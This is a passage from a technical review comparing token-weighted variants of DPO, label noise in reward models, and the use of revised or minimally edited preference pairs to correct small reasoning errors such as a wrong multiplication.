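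A weight multiplies the token's gradient, so it has little effect where that gradient is tiny. If the model gives 418 a probability of 0.99, the gradient norm is 0.02, and a weight of 2 raises it to 0.04. Matching the norm at a probability of 0.11 would take a weight of 89. None of the methods below gives a rejected token a weight close to that in practice. When the model gives the wrong token a high probability, the correction still has to come from the chosen response.

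Weights also break the derivation of DPO, so in practice a weighted loss has to be justified by its results. In the original derivation, the sum $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers share a prompt. With a different weight at each position, every position has its own such sum, which depends on the text so far, and these sums no longer cancel after the answers first diverge. Dutulescu and colleagues accept this and call their weighted loss a surrogate. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *TGDPO* that dropping the leftover terms does not change the direction in which a pair pushes the model. But it does change how much each pair counts relative to the others, because the terms sit inside $\sigma$.

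### Comparing two models

The approach closest to cDPO is that of Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*. They use one model that leans towards good answers, $\pi^+$, and one that leans towards bad ones, $\pi^-$, and compute

$$d_t = \log\frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

which they cut off below −0.5 and above 1.5. A chosen token gets the weight $e^{d_t}$ and a rejected one $e^{-d_t}$.

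Suppose $\pi^+$ gives the right number, 408, a probability of 0.90 and the wrong number, 418, a probability of 0.08, while $\pi^-$ gives them 0.30 and 0.60. The cut-off reduces the wrong number's weight from 7.5 to 1.65, the most that any rejected token can have. The right number gets 3.0, out of a possible 4.5. A routine "24" that both models find equally likely keeps a weight of 1. Where the pencil pair first diverges, the weights on the two numbers together widen the gap between the logits about 1.8 times as fast as DPO does at the same pair weight. The method therefore strengthens the correction, but it rewards the right number more than it penalises the wrong one.

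Liu and colleagues obtained the two models in three ways: by giving one model opposite instructions, by supervised training on the chosen and the rejected responses separately, and by running DPO once normally and once with the labels swapped. The third method worked best. In tests with Llama 2 7B on a dataset about safe answers, a judge model rated 96.7% of Llama's answers safe with this method, compared with 75.9% with opposite instructions and 74.4% after DPO.

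The best version is somewhat circular, because ordinary DPO, with its equal coefficients, produced both of the models used to compute the weights. If both models gave 418 the same probability, $d_t$ would be zero and the weight would be 1. The weights can only amplify distinctions that DPO has already learned. Their success therefore gives some support to Rafailov and colleagues, and suggests that a single run of DPO doesn't make full use of the distinctions it learns.

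The improvement is weak evidence about isolated errors, because the tests covered safety, helpfulness and summaries, and an unsafe answer is usually unsafe in many places. As a control, the study used random weights, which brought the share of safe answers down to 21%. This is weaker evidence than it looks that placing the weights correctly matters. Liu and colleagues describe the random weights as lying between the two cut-offs, −0.5 and 1.5. If that is literally what they used, a quarter of the weights were negative, and training rewarded those tokens in unsafe answers and penalised them in safe ones.

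### Reusing the rewards of a finished DPO model

TGDPO takes its weights directly from the implicit rewards. Zhu and colleagues first train a model with DPO, compute $\hat r_t$ for every token, and then train again from the start with

$$w^+_t = 1 + \alpha\,\hat r_t, \qquad w^-_t = 1 - \alpha\,\hat r_t.$$

If the first run made 418 less likely, its reward is negative and its weight in the second run is above one.

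The effect is small, however. Suppose the first run made 418 a hundred times less likely, which changes its log-probability by −4.6. One of the paper's main experiments, with Llama 3 8B, used $\alpha = 0.5$ and rewards from a model trained with $\beta = 0.01$. The reward is then −0.046 and the weight is 1.023. Even at $\alpha = 2$, the largest value in the study, the weight is 1.09.

In that experiment, TGDPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 41.7% to 43.9%, and on Arena-Hard, another test of chat answers, from 30.4% to 34.3%. When Zhu and colleagues continued training until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rates dropped to 30.7% and 17.9%, while TGDPO's held steady. Weights that differ from one by only a few per cent seem unable to produce such differences. The code may scale the rewards differently from the published formula, or the runs may have differed in another setting.

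Two further results also suggest that the rewards contributed little. Quadrupling $\alpha$ left the scores almost unchanged, as did taking the rewards from a much weaker DPO model. Zhu and colleagues see the second result as a sign that the method is robust to poor rewards, but a small contribution from the rewards would also explain it.

The signs of the token rewards can be wrong too. When DPO makes the chosen responses less likely, many correct tokens have negative rewards, and TGDPO gives them less weight in the chosen response and more in the rejected one.

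### Influence on the end of the answer

A token could also count as important if the rest of the answer depends on it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, take the highest logit at the last position of an answer and measure how sensitive it is to each earlier token. They do this with the gradient $\nabla_{e_t}$ with respect to the token's input vector $e_t$. The weight mixes this sensitivity with a bell curve over positions:

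$$w_t = \lambda\,\frac{\lVert\nabla_{e_t} z_{\max}\rVert_1}{\sum_u \lVert\nabla_{e_u} z_{\max}\rVert_1} + (1-\lambda)\,P(t).$$

The curve $P$ peaks in the middle of the answer because language models tend to attend too little to the middle of a text. The curve also steadies the noisy gradients.

This is a poor guide for the pencil answer. The last prediction is the full stop after "pencils in all", which would be just as likely after the right product, so the model's sensitivity to 418 there is probably low. The bell curve peaks over "the school" and gives the number, the eighteenth of 22 tokens, about half as much weight. It would give more weight to an error in the middle of a long solution, but also to the correct text around it.

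Yang and colleagues report that their method, TI-DPO, averages 62.3 across their benchmarks, higher than the other methods they tested. TI-DPO also includes a second loss, which pulls the model's own answers towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Dutulescu and colleagues later tested the weights without this second loss and got a slightly lower average than DPO (40.91 against 41.02). They object that sensitivity measures how much the output depends on a token, but not whether penalising that token would do harm.

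### Weights that change during training

The methods described so far fix their weights before the main run. Zhao and colleagues object that the implicit rewards keep shifting during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and compared the 20% of tokens with the largest rewards (positive or negative) early and late in training. The two sets overlapped by 56%.

Their method, Se-DPO, recomputes the weights at every step. To decide what the weights should be, they treat each implicit reward as a true reward $r^*_t$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$, and look for the weights that make the weighted total least noisy for a fixed amount of signal. That means minimising $\sum_t w_t^2\sigma_t^2$ while holding $\sum_t w_t\lvert r^*_t\rvert$ constant, and the solution is

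$$w_t \propto \frac{\lvert r^*_t\rvert}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

The current implicit reward stands in for $r^*_t$, and the reference model's entropy stands in for the noise. Because these substitutes are rough, a very small neural network, trained along with the model, turns the two numbers into a weight. The weights in each answer average one.

In the pencil problem, making the margin less noisy conflicts with correcting the wrong token. With probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 for the three products, the entropy is about 0.5. For a routine token with a probability of 0.99, it can be as low as 0.06. If the network followed the formula, the log-probability of 418 would have to move about nine times as far as the routine token's to receive the same weight. The formula therefore favours positions where the model was already confident.

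A confident error has low entropy, but its weight stays small until its log-probability changes, which happens slowly under DPO. In a minimal pair, the log-probability of the right number would change first, so that number would receive the extra weight. Because the weight depends on the absolute value of the change, a correct word in the rejected response that has lost probability by accident also gets the same weight as an error that has lost as much, and the method can make that accidental loss worse.

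In chat, Se-DPO raised Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6%, and from 38.2% to 47.4% after a correction for length. Training the 3-billion-parameter model took only 7% longer than with DPO. But on MT-Bench, which rates answers out of ten, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. In a second run, with a different model ranking the training answers, it fell from 8.0 to 7.4. Zhao and colleagues give scores by category only for the second run, in which the model scored above 9 for writing and role play, but 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for code and 3.9 for mathematics. They don't give the same breakdown for DPO, so the weights may not have caused the weakness. Still, Se-DPO has not yet been shown to help in these subjects, where one wrong token matters most.

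Whether the weights need to change during training is also unsettled. Zhao and colleagues tested a version with frozen weights, which scored 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.2 3B, against 34.2% for the full method and 29.6% for DPO. But they froze the weights after about 4% of training, when the rewards were still mostly noise. TGDPO, whose fixed weights come from a finished model, scored 35.8% in the same comparison, though it did worse than Se-DPO on Arena-Hard.

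### Agreement with the chosen response

GAW-PO doesn't try to measure how important a token is. Dutulescu and colleagues ask instead whether penalising a rejected token would undo something that the chosen response teaches. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the rejected token's log-probability, $g_{\text{pair}}$ for the gradient of the chosen response in the same pair, and $g_{\text{all}}$ for the average over all chosen responses in the dataset. The score and the weight are

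$$s_t = \max\big(g_t \cdot g_{\text{pair}},\; g_t \cdot g_{\text{all}}\big), \qquad w^-_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_u \lvert s_u\rvert}\right).$$

A high score means the token and the chosen responses pull the model in the same direction, so the token gets a low weight. Chosen tokens always have a weight of 1.

The fraction inside $\sigma$ lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. In the pencil pair, the "24" in the shared opening follows the same text in both responses, so its score is positive and its weight is below 0.5. The gradient of 418 opposes that of 408, because any probability one gains comes largely from the other. 418, the wrong number, could therefore keep up to 73% of its DPO coefficient, at most 2.7 times as much as the most protected token. But if the model gave 418 a probability of 0.99, its gradient and score would both be close to zero. Its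 weight would then be about 0.5, which would halve an already tiny penalty.

The experiments started with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after supervised training and used about 209,000 preference pairs from Olmo 3's own DPO data. The table gives scores averaged over three random seeds, and the overall average covers eleven benchmarks. BBH is a collection of reasoning tasks, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and Omega 500 tests whether mathematical skills carry over to new kinds of problem.

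| Training | Average of 11 | MATH | BBH | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | Omega 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.86 | 67.7 | 44.4 | 20.3 | 31.5 | 11.5 |
| DPO | 41.02 | 68.7 | 45.5 | 21.4 | 33.3 | 12.3 |
| IPO | 40.66 | 68.1 | 45.4 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 12.5 |
| SimPO | 40.63 | 68.6 | 45.5 | 21.1 | 32.1 | 11.9 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | 69.3 | 45.1 | 21.2 | 31.6 | 12.1 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | 69.4 | 45.3 | 21.9 | 34.1 | 12.3 |
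| GAW-PO | 41.99 | 70.4 | 49.8 | 24.8 | 29.8 | 11.6 |

GAW-PO has the best average score and leads on eight benchmarks. Without BBH and LiveCodeBench, its average lead over DPO would shrink from about 1.0 to 0.3 points. On GPQA it scores 3.5 points below DPO and 1.7 below the untrained model. The difference on Omega 500 is within the variation between seeds.

The comparison isn't quite even, because GAW-PO used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, while DPO and most of the other methods used a fifth of that. In separate runs, Dutulescu and colleagues trained DPO and GAW-PO at the same learning rate with seven values of $\beta$ from 0.2 down to 0.002, and the two methods behaved similarly at the larger values. Much of the one-point lead at $\beta = 0.1$ may therefore come from the learning rate.

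DPO did best at a $\beta$ of about 0.02, got much worse below that and lost almost all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as $\beta$ fell and reached an average of 47.82 at 0.002, better than DPO at any setting. Its deficits on GPQA and Omega 500 also disappeared, with scores of 35.0 and 12.3. At such a small $\beta$, the pair weight doesn't fall below 0.05 until the margin is about 1,500, so training keeps lowering the probability of the rejected response long after the model has learned to avoid it. DPO's collapse at small $\beta$ fits the view that its penalty does too much damage to correct text.

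### Is it the selection or the smaller penalty?

GAW-PO roughly halves the total penalty, which might explain its success regardless of which tokens it penalises less. Dutulescu and colleagues tested this at $\beta = 0.002$ with two controls. One gave every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, which is GAW-PO's average weight. The other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. They also tried a version of GAW-PO that sorts the chosen responses into two groups and uses each group's average gradient instead of $g_{\text{all}}$.

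| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 | MATH | BBH | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 76.6 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| GAW-PO with two groups | 46.60 | 76.8 | 67.2 | 63.0 |
| Same weight for all | 45.73 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.4 |
| Random weights | 44.46 | 76.6 | 64.0 | 53.9 |

A single weight for all tokens, with no attempt to find the error, was enough to prevent the collapse. The algebra suggests why. If every rejected token has the weight $w$, the bracket in the DPO gradient becomes

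$$\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - w\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) = w\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big] + (1-w)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

At $w = 0.489$, the control is about half DPO and half supervised training on the chosen response. It is therefore close to the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues added, except that its supervised part also shrinks with the pair weight.

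Choosing the tokens added another 2.1 points on average, but more than half of that came from HumanEval+. The version with two groups also selects tokens by their gradients, yet on HumanEval+ it did hardly better than the uniform weight. With four or eight groups, the score returned to about 75.6. A drop this large from a small change in the method suggests that results on this benchmark are unstable at this $\beta$. On MATH, all four versions scored within 0.2 points of one another, so the study found no benefit for mathematics from choosing which tokens to spare.

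The selection also takes a lot of compute. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, even though the researchers calculated gradients only for a small set of added parameters. They can reuse the weights in later runs on the same data. The best versions of TIS-DPO and TGDPO each need at least one extra trained model.

### Sparing correct text or pushing harder on the error

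GAW-PO never gives a rejected token more weight than DPO does. In the runs at equal learning rates, the wrong token started with a smaller coefficient than under DPO, and the model still did better at small $\beta$. The improvement can't come from a larger coefficient on the error. It must come from the smaller penalty on the rest of the rejected response, which leaves the chosen response with more influence on the text that the two share. (The optimiser rescales each update, so the error's share of the total can still grow.)

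GAW-PO gives conflicting tokens a higher weight than the uniform 0.489, up to 0.73, and gives protected tokens a lower one. Its lead over the uniform weight could come from either change, and the controls don't separate the two.

Studies of methods that do raise weights leave the same gap. TIS-DPO raises some weights and lowers others in both responses. In the comparison on Olmo 3, it did 0.3 points better than DPO at the same learning rate. Se-DPO keeps the average weight at one, so it can't raise one token's weight without lowering another's. TGDPO's $\alpha$ strengthens both changes at once. Zhang and colleagues did vary the weight on the faulty part of a program, but they multiplied the reward for its correct counterpart by the same factor.

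A small change to TIS-DPO would test the two effects separately. All chosen weights would stay at 1, and only the cut-offs for the rejected response would change. In one version, $d_t$ couldn't fall below zero, so no rejected weight would exceed 1 and the method could only reduce the penalty on correct text. In the other, $d_t$ couldn't rise above zero, so no rejected weight would be less than 1 and the method could only push harder on suspected errors. Both versions would be run on pairs with a known wrong token. Recording that token's probability and the model's accuracy would show which effect matters for small errors.

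## Which preference pairs teach a model to avoid a small error?

Masks, token weights and likelihood terms all rely on the preference labels being correct. If a rater prefers the answer with the wrong product, 418, DPO teaches the model that error, and a method that singles out the critical token teaches it faster. Researchers disagree about how similar the two answers in a pair should be, even when the labels are correct.

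### Does the label record the error?

In mathematics, the most dependable labels come from checking the final answer. A program compares a response's answer, such as 418, with the known answer, 408, so the quality of the writing doesn't affect the label. This check misses errors that leave the final answer correct. In "17 × 24 = 340 + 78 = 408", for example, 78 should be 68, but a second mistake in the addition cancels the first. When there is no known answer to check against, developers rely on people, language models acting as judges, or reward models.

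*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on subtle errors. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement" is wrong, but it scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. If we read these scores as Bradley–Terry rewards, the reward model prefers the correct sentence to the one-word alteration 50.2% of the time, and to the longer wrong version 45.5% of the time.

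For each prompt, the benchmark has three right and three wrong answers, written in a concise, a detailed and a formatted style. Skywork-Reward, one of the best models in the test, ranked the right answer higher in 70.1% of all comparisons, but in only 46.6%, below chance, when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. *RRM* (2024) offers a simple explanation for this kind of bias. If 80% of the winning answers in the training data are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

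Only the chat questions in RM-Bench have deliberately inserted errors. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o solved each problem several times, and the researchers took one right and one wrong solution. These solutions can differ in many places, so the scores don't show whether a reward model would detect a single multiplication error. The scores also date from 2024, and newer reward models may do better. *RM-R1* (2025) and *AdaJudge* (2026) still use the benchmark.

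Liu and colleagues also used DPO-trained models as reward models, scoring each answer by its gain in log-probability. These models did better than comparable ones trained as separate classifiers, so DPO doesn't seem to particularly impair a model's ability to recognise subtle errors.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) changed the question instead of the answer. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a reward model picked one. This raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. When the researchers hid the question from the reward model, accuracy was still 66.1%.

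A reward model can catch "17 × 24 = 418" without the question, but it needs the question to catch "Each of the 19 boxes holds 24 pencils, so the school has 456", which is internally consistent and answers a different problem. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models mainly assess internal consistency is a little too strong. With a weaker Llama model and a choice of eight solutions, hiding the question removed 3.0 of the 10.4 points gained by selection. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones also changed the scores a lot, so the reward models do compare the numbers in the question and the solution when they have both.

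Model judges can differ from people too. *TD-DPO* tests replies to autistic children, where the error is to go along with a child's wrong answer or change of subject. After DPO, a human expert judged 79.7% of a Llama 3 model's replies free of this error. GPT-4.1 gave a similar figure, 78.6%, but DeepSeek-V4 gave 85.7%, so it probably missed some errors that the expert caught.

Pairs built to contain one small error also need checking. For RM-Bench, GPT-4o answered 519 factual questions and then produced versions of its answers with errors inserted. Human annotators dropped a question if the original answer was wrong or the inserted error was missing, and at most 183 questions remained. In *TD-DPO*, an expert rejected about 9% of the pairs that GPT-4.1 had helped to build. Without such checks, these faulty pairs would enter training as ties or with the wrong label.

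### What wrong labels do to the signal

Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of its margin. At the start of training, the pair weight is one half with either labelling, so a mislabelled pencil pair raises the probability of 418 just as strongly as a correctly labelled one lowers it.

Suppose that many similar pairs test the same product and that a share $a$ of their labels is right, with independent mistakes. Let $\Delta$ be the margin in favour of the right answer. The average DPO loss is

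$$-a\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-a)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = a$, so the loss is lowest at

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

For IPO, the same calculation gives $(2a-1)/(2\tau)$. The average push at the start shrinks by the factor $2a-1$ under both losses.

| Share of labels that are right | Average push at the start | Ideal margin under DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | Ideal margin under IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ |
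|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | no limit | 5.0 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 46.6% | −0.07 | −1.4 | −0.3 |

If a model gives 418 a probability of 0.99 and 408 a probability of 0.001, correcting it takes a margin of about 6.9. With 70% of the labels right, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ could still correct it, although slowly. At $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal margin would be only 1.7, which is too small.

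Real labelling mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A bias towards long answers affects all of a rater's labels, so more pairs from the same rater won't average it out. DPO also gives mislabelled pairs more weight as the model learns. Once training on other pairs has produced a margin of 10 in favour of 408, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.27 and a mislabelled one has 0.73.

If both answers in a tied pair contain 418 after the same text, the terms for 418 cancel in the DPO margin, and the model learns nothing about the product from the pair. If the preceding text differs, DPO raises the probability of 418 after the chosen answer's text and lowers it after the rejected answer's. If the label is random, the ideal margin is zero, so the pair trains the model to keep the reference model's relative preference between the two answers. More often, a feature such as length decides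 the label, and the model learns to favour that feature.

Changing the loss can't correct for an error that the label doesn't reflect. On a mislabelled pair, an added likelihood term directly raises the probability of the wrong token, 418, and a token weight above one strengthens the update towards it.

### Revising an answer to isolate the error

Razin and colleagues found that a Llama model refused unsafe requests far less often after DPO on pairs of similar answers. They advise choosing pairs with distinct answers and use the CHES score to filter them. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead recommend pairs with similar answers. They argue that when two answers differ in many irrelevant ways, a model can't learn which difference the label reflects.

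In one dataset, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo was asked to improve each answer with minimal changes. The original became the rejected response and the revision the chosen one. In one example, the original counts two Paris restaurants in a table that lists three. The revision corrects the number but also rewords much of the rest of the answer.

They trained with DPO and with several other losses, including their own APO-zero:

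$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta G(y^+)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta G(y^-)\big).$$

This loss rewards a gain in the chosen response's own log-probability, so it always penalises a fall. The table gives the improvement, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

| Training pairs | DPO: June test | August test | APO-zero: June test | August test |
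|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision over the model's answer | 0.55 | 5.05 | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| Two of the model's own answers, ranked by GPT-4-turbo | 4.00 | 5.20 | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| Two answers from other models, ranked by a judge | 1.10 | 4.30 | 0.80 | 4.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo's separate answer over the model's answer | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

With DPO, the revised pairs were no better than pairs of the model's own answers, and clearly worse on the June test. With APO-zero, the revised pairs were the best on both tests. These figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints in each run, which inflates all of them. Averaged over the checkpoints, revised pairs with APO-zero gained 2.9 and 4.4 points on the two tests, while DPO on the model's own answers gained 0.6 and 2.7.

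DPO improved Llama when the chosen responses were GPT-4-turbo's revisions, but made it worse when they were answers GPT-4-turbo had written separately. This comparison shows the benefit of revising most clearly because the same model wrote the chosen responses in both datasets.

APO-zero suits similar pairs, probably because it gives each response its own coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(\beta G)\,\sigma(-\beta G)$, which shrinks as that response moves away from its starting point. Suppose the chosen response has gained 5 units and the rejected one has lost 20. At $\beta = 0.1$ the coefficients are 0.0235 and 0.0105, so the terms for a shared opening don't cancel, as they would under DPO, and training makes the opening more likely.

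### Repairing the answer with a guide

In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) also had GPT-4 repair the rejected response, but showed GPT-4 the original chosen response as a guide. They tested the new pairs with plain DPO and with a weighted loss. The table gives average accuracy for Llama 2 7B on four question-answering and four mathematics benchmarks, and the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2.

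| Training | Questions | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 59.0 | 47.6 | 7.5 |
| DPO, original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
| DPO, pairs with a shared opening | 60.9 | 47.8 | 15.2 |
| DPO, repaired pairs | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 |
| Weighted loss, original pairs | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Weighted loss, repaired pairs | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |

Repairing the pairs improved plain DPO in all three areas, though by only 0.8 points in mathematics. The gain on GSM8K was 1.3 points, about one standard error.

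Pairs that shared only an opening didn't help. In these pairs, the model wrote the rejected response by continuing the start of the chosen one. The shared opening cancels in the margin, but the rest of the two responses can differ as much as before. The continuation may also be correct, in which case DPO penalises a correct answer.

The original mathematics pairs may have had the same problem. Their rejected responses were the model's own outputs, and the model solves more than half of GSM8K's test problems. If a rejected solution was already right, a careful editor would change little, and the two responses would largely cancel in the loss. Similar pairs may therefore help partly by limiting the damage from bad labels.

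At its best setting, the weighted loss multiplies the coefficient of each token that differs between the answers by $1 + \min(1/p,\,3)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A wrong 418 with probability 0.99 gets a weight of 2.01, which raises its gradient norm only from 0.02 to 0.04. In a minimal pair, however, a correct 408 with probability 0.001 gets a weight of 4. This makes the correction at that position about four times as strong as under DPO at the same pair weight, and nearly all of the increase comes from the chosen response.

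Jiang and colleagues give less weight to tokens the model is confident about because they saw during DPO training that the first token in a wrong passage of several tokens usually had a low probability, while the later ones had higher probabilities. DPO's gradients are therefore already larger at the start of the passage.

When they planted errors in the chosen response instead of repairing the rejected one, the mathematics average with the weighted loss fell from 49.6 to 48.7 and the chat win rate from 22.4% to 18.9%. Planted errors probably resemble the model's real mistakes less closely. The same concern applies to the constructed errors in RISE and TAB-PO, although TAB-PO bases many of its errors on the model's own confusions.

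### Similar wording is not enough

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues distinguished similar wording from useful differences. They sorted 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs into six equal groups by edit distance and ran DPO on each group separately.

| Edit distance | Win rate after DPO | Average gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 7.7% | 3.3 |
| 0.70 | 9.5% | 4.9 |
| 0.73 | 10.5% | 4.9 |
| 0.76 | 10.0% | 5.3 |
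| 0.83 | 8.6% | 6.3 |
| 0.95 | 7.9% | 13.0 |

Training on either the most similar or the least similar pairs did little better than no preference training (7.5%). The gradient was smallest for the most similar pairs, as expected when the contributions from shared text cancel. On this evidence alone, one might advise against similar pairs.

But repairing the pairs in the most similar group reduced their edit distance further, from 0.57 to 0.45, and raised the win rate to 10.8%. A small edit distance alone therefore can't explain the group's lower win rate before the repair. More likely, the original answers differed in ways that had little to do with quality.

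GPT-4.1 created the pairs in *TD-DPO* by editing a model's replies. It corrected a reply with minimal changes if the error was present and inserted the error if it wasn't. The replies are in Chinese and average only 13 to 17 characters, and the two in a training pair are about 37% similar by edit distance.

Plain DPO corrected this error well, raising the share of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's replies that GPT-4.1 judged acceptable from 58.2% to 86.8%. The weighted loss raised it to 92.3%. When the researchers built the pairs without asking for minimal changes, DPO reached 84.1% and the weighted loss 87.9%. All five methods they tried did worse with these pairs, but the test has only 182 cases, so DPO's drop amounts to five replies.

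As a side effect, DPO also lengthened the average reply from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens and raised the share of repeated four-token sequences from 1.0% to 4.1%. With the weighted loss, replies averaged 7.8 tokens and repetition fell to 0.3%.

To find the cause, the researchers measured how much each method had changed the probabilities of tokens in correct replies. The probabilities of tokens that differ between the two answers changed by nearly the same amount under both methods, but DPO changed those of shared tokens more. The weighted loss doubles the penalty on differing tokens in the rejected response and halves it on shared ones, but the doubling evidently had little effect on the correct tokens at the error. On these short replies, DPO taught the correction but did worse because it damaged the shared text.

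### Do the two sides disagree?

The CHES score measures similarity by comparing a model's hidden states, while the studies that favour similar pairs count shared or edited text. Two refusals can use different words and still produce similar hidden states. In the test by Razin and colleagues, edit distance didn't predict displacement, so their advice to choose distinct pairs means pairs with different hidden states, not pairs with few words in common.

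What a model can learn from the differences between two answers also varies from pair to pair. When both answers refuse a request, the model can learn little from their differences about whether to refuse. When one answer is a revision of the other, they are supposed to differ only in ways that matter. *DCRM* uses the same principle to define a good pair.

The choice of loss accounts for part of the remaining disagreement. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments, similar pairs brought the largest gains when the loss also discouraged lowering the probability of the chosen response. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of held-out answers started relatively high and later fell, as expected from the argument for distinct pairs. But this happened with all four datasets, so similar pairs weren't the only cause. RISE included a likelihood term to guard against such a drop, although removing the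 term lowered the score by less than a point.

A revision keeps much of the model's own wording, so it is probably more on-policy (closer to what the model would write) than a fresh answer from GPT-4-turbo. That alone could explain some of the advantage revisions have over separately written answers. It wouldn't explain an advantage over pairs of the model's own answers, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found no such advantage with plain DPO.

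None of these studies used pairs as close as the pencil pair, whose edit distance is about 0.05 on the scale Jiang and colleagues used. Even the revisions by GPT-4-turbo differ from the originals by about 1,100 single-character edits on average, compared with about 1,260 for two separate answers by the same model. The small edits in RISE come closer, and they improved accuracy. The results therefore favour similar pairs when the label is right and the difference is the error, preferably with some protection for the chosen response. They don't support selecting similar pairs from a general dataset by edit distance.

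### Training on the correction alone

The most extreme way to isolate an error is to train only on its correction. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, do this without a rejected response. A model writes its reasoning until an editor finds the first violation of an instruction. The editor replaces as little text as possible and the model continues from there, repeating the process up to ten times. Training applies cross-entropy, the ordinary supervised loss $-\log p$, only to the replacement tokens, which average fewer than two per correction. A second loss term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the text it wrote after each correction.

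The instructions specify the form of the reasoning, such as using only capital letters, avoiding commas or writing in a given language. Scripts make the simple edits, and GPT-5 makes the others. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B as percentages. The last column shows accuracy on olympiad mathematics problems without any such instruction, to check for lost ability.

| Training | Trained kinds of instruction | New kinds of instruction | Olympiad problems |
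|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Supervised, whole corrected responses | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Supervised, GPT-5's responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning, one score per response | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Corrections only, collected once | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Corrections only, updated during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The comparison between training on whole corrected responses and training on corrections collected once uses the same text for both. Restricting the loss to the corrected tokens raised compliance from 40% to 87%. The second loss term isn't the main reason for this gain, since compliance was still 85% without it. However, removing the term reduced compliance with new kinds of instruction from 68% to 30%.

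This is strong evidence of a kind of dilution that DPO doesn't have. If supervised training averages the loss over a response of 2,000 tokens, six corrected tokens supply 0.3% of the terms, and each has a tiny coefficient. DPO adds up log-probabilities without dividing by length, and the opening that the two responses share cancels out.

The rejected response adds little to the logit gradient against confident errors and much more against errors that the model already makes rarely. Suppose the model gives 418 a probability of 0.99 after "17 × 24 =" and the correction is 408. Cross-entropy training on 408 lowers the logit of 418 by 0.99 units, and DPO with the same coefficient lowers it by 1 unit. If the model already gives 408 a probability of 0.84 and 418 a probability of 0.11, cross-entropy lowers the logit of 418 by only 0.11 units, while DPO still lowers it by 1 unit.

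Yakovleva and colleagues also write down a DPO version, in which the corrected and original tokens form a pair after the same text. In the pencil problem, the prompt would end at "17 × 24 =", with 408 as the chosen response and 418 as the rejected one. The margin could not come from differences in style, and DPO would have no later text to penalise. Similar output vectors could still cause displacement. Yakovleva and colleagues leave comparing this loss with cross-entropy and correcting substantive reasoning errors to future work.

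Extending the method to arithmetic would require an editor that can find a wrong product. In a further experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues trained the model to draft an answer, review it against the user's instructions and revise it if necessary. The model flagged and revised only 18% of 631 faulty drafts, but 62% of those revisions succeeded. Most of the remaining errors were in drafts the model had not flagged.

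## Does reinforcement learning with one score per answer have the same weakness?

Developers of reasoning models often train them on mathematics and code with reinforcement learning, which needs no preference pairs. The model writes several answers to each problem, a checker scores each answer as a whole, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A solution that goes wrong only at 418 gets the same score as one that makes no sense. The scores therefore give no more information about where an error is than DPO's labels do. But the current model writes the answers, which changes which errors receive a strong penalty.

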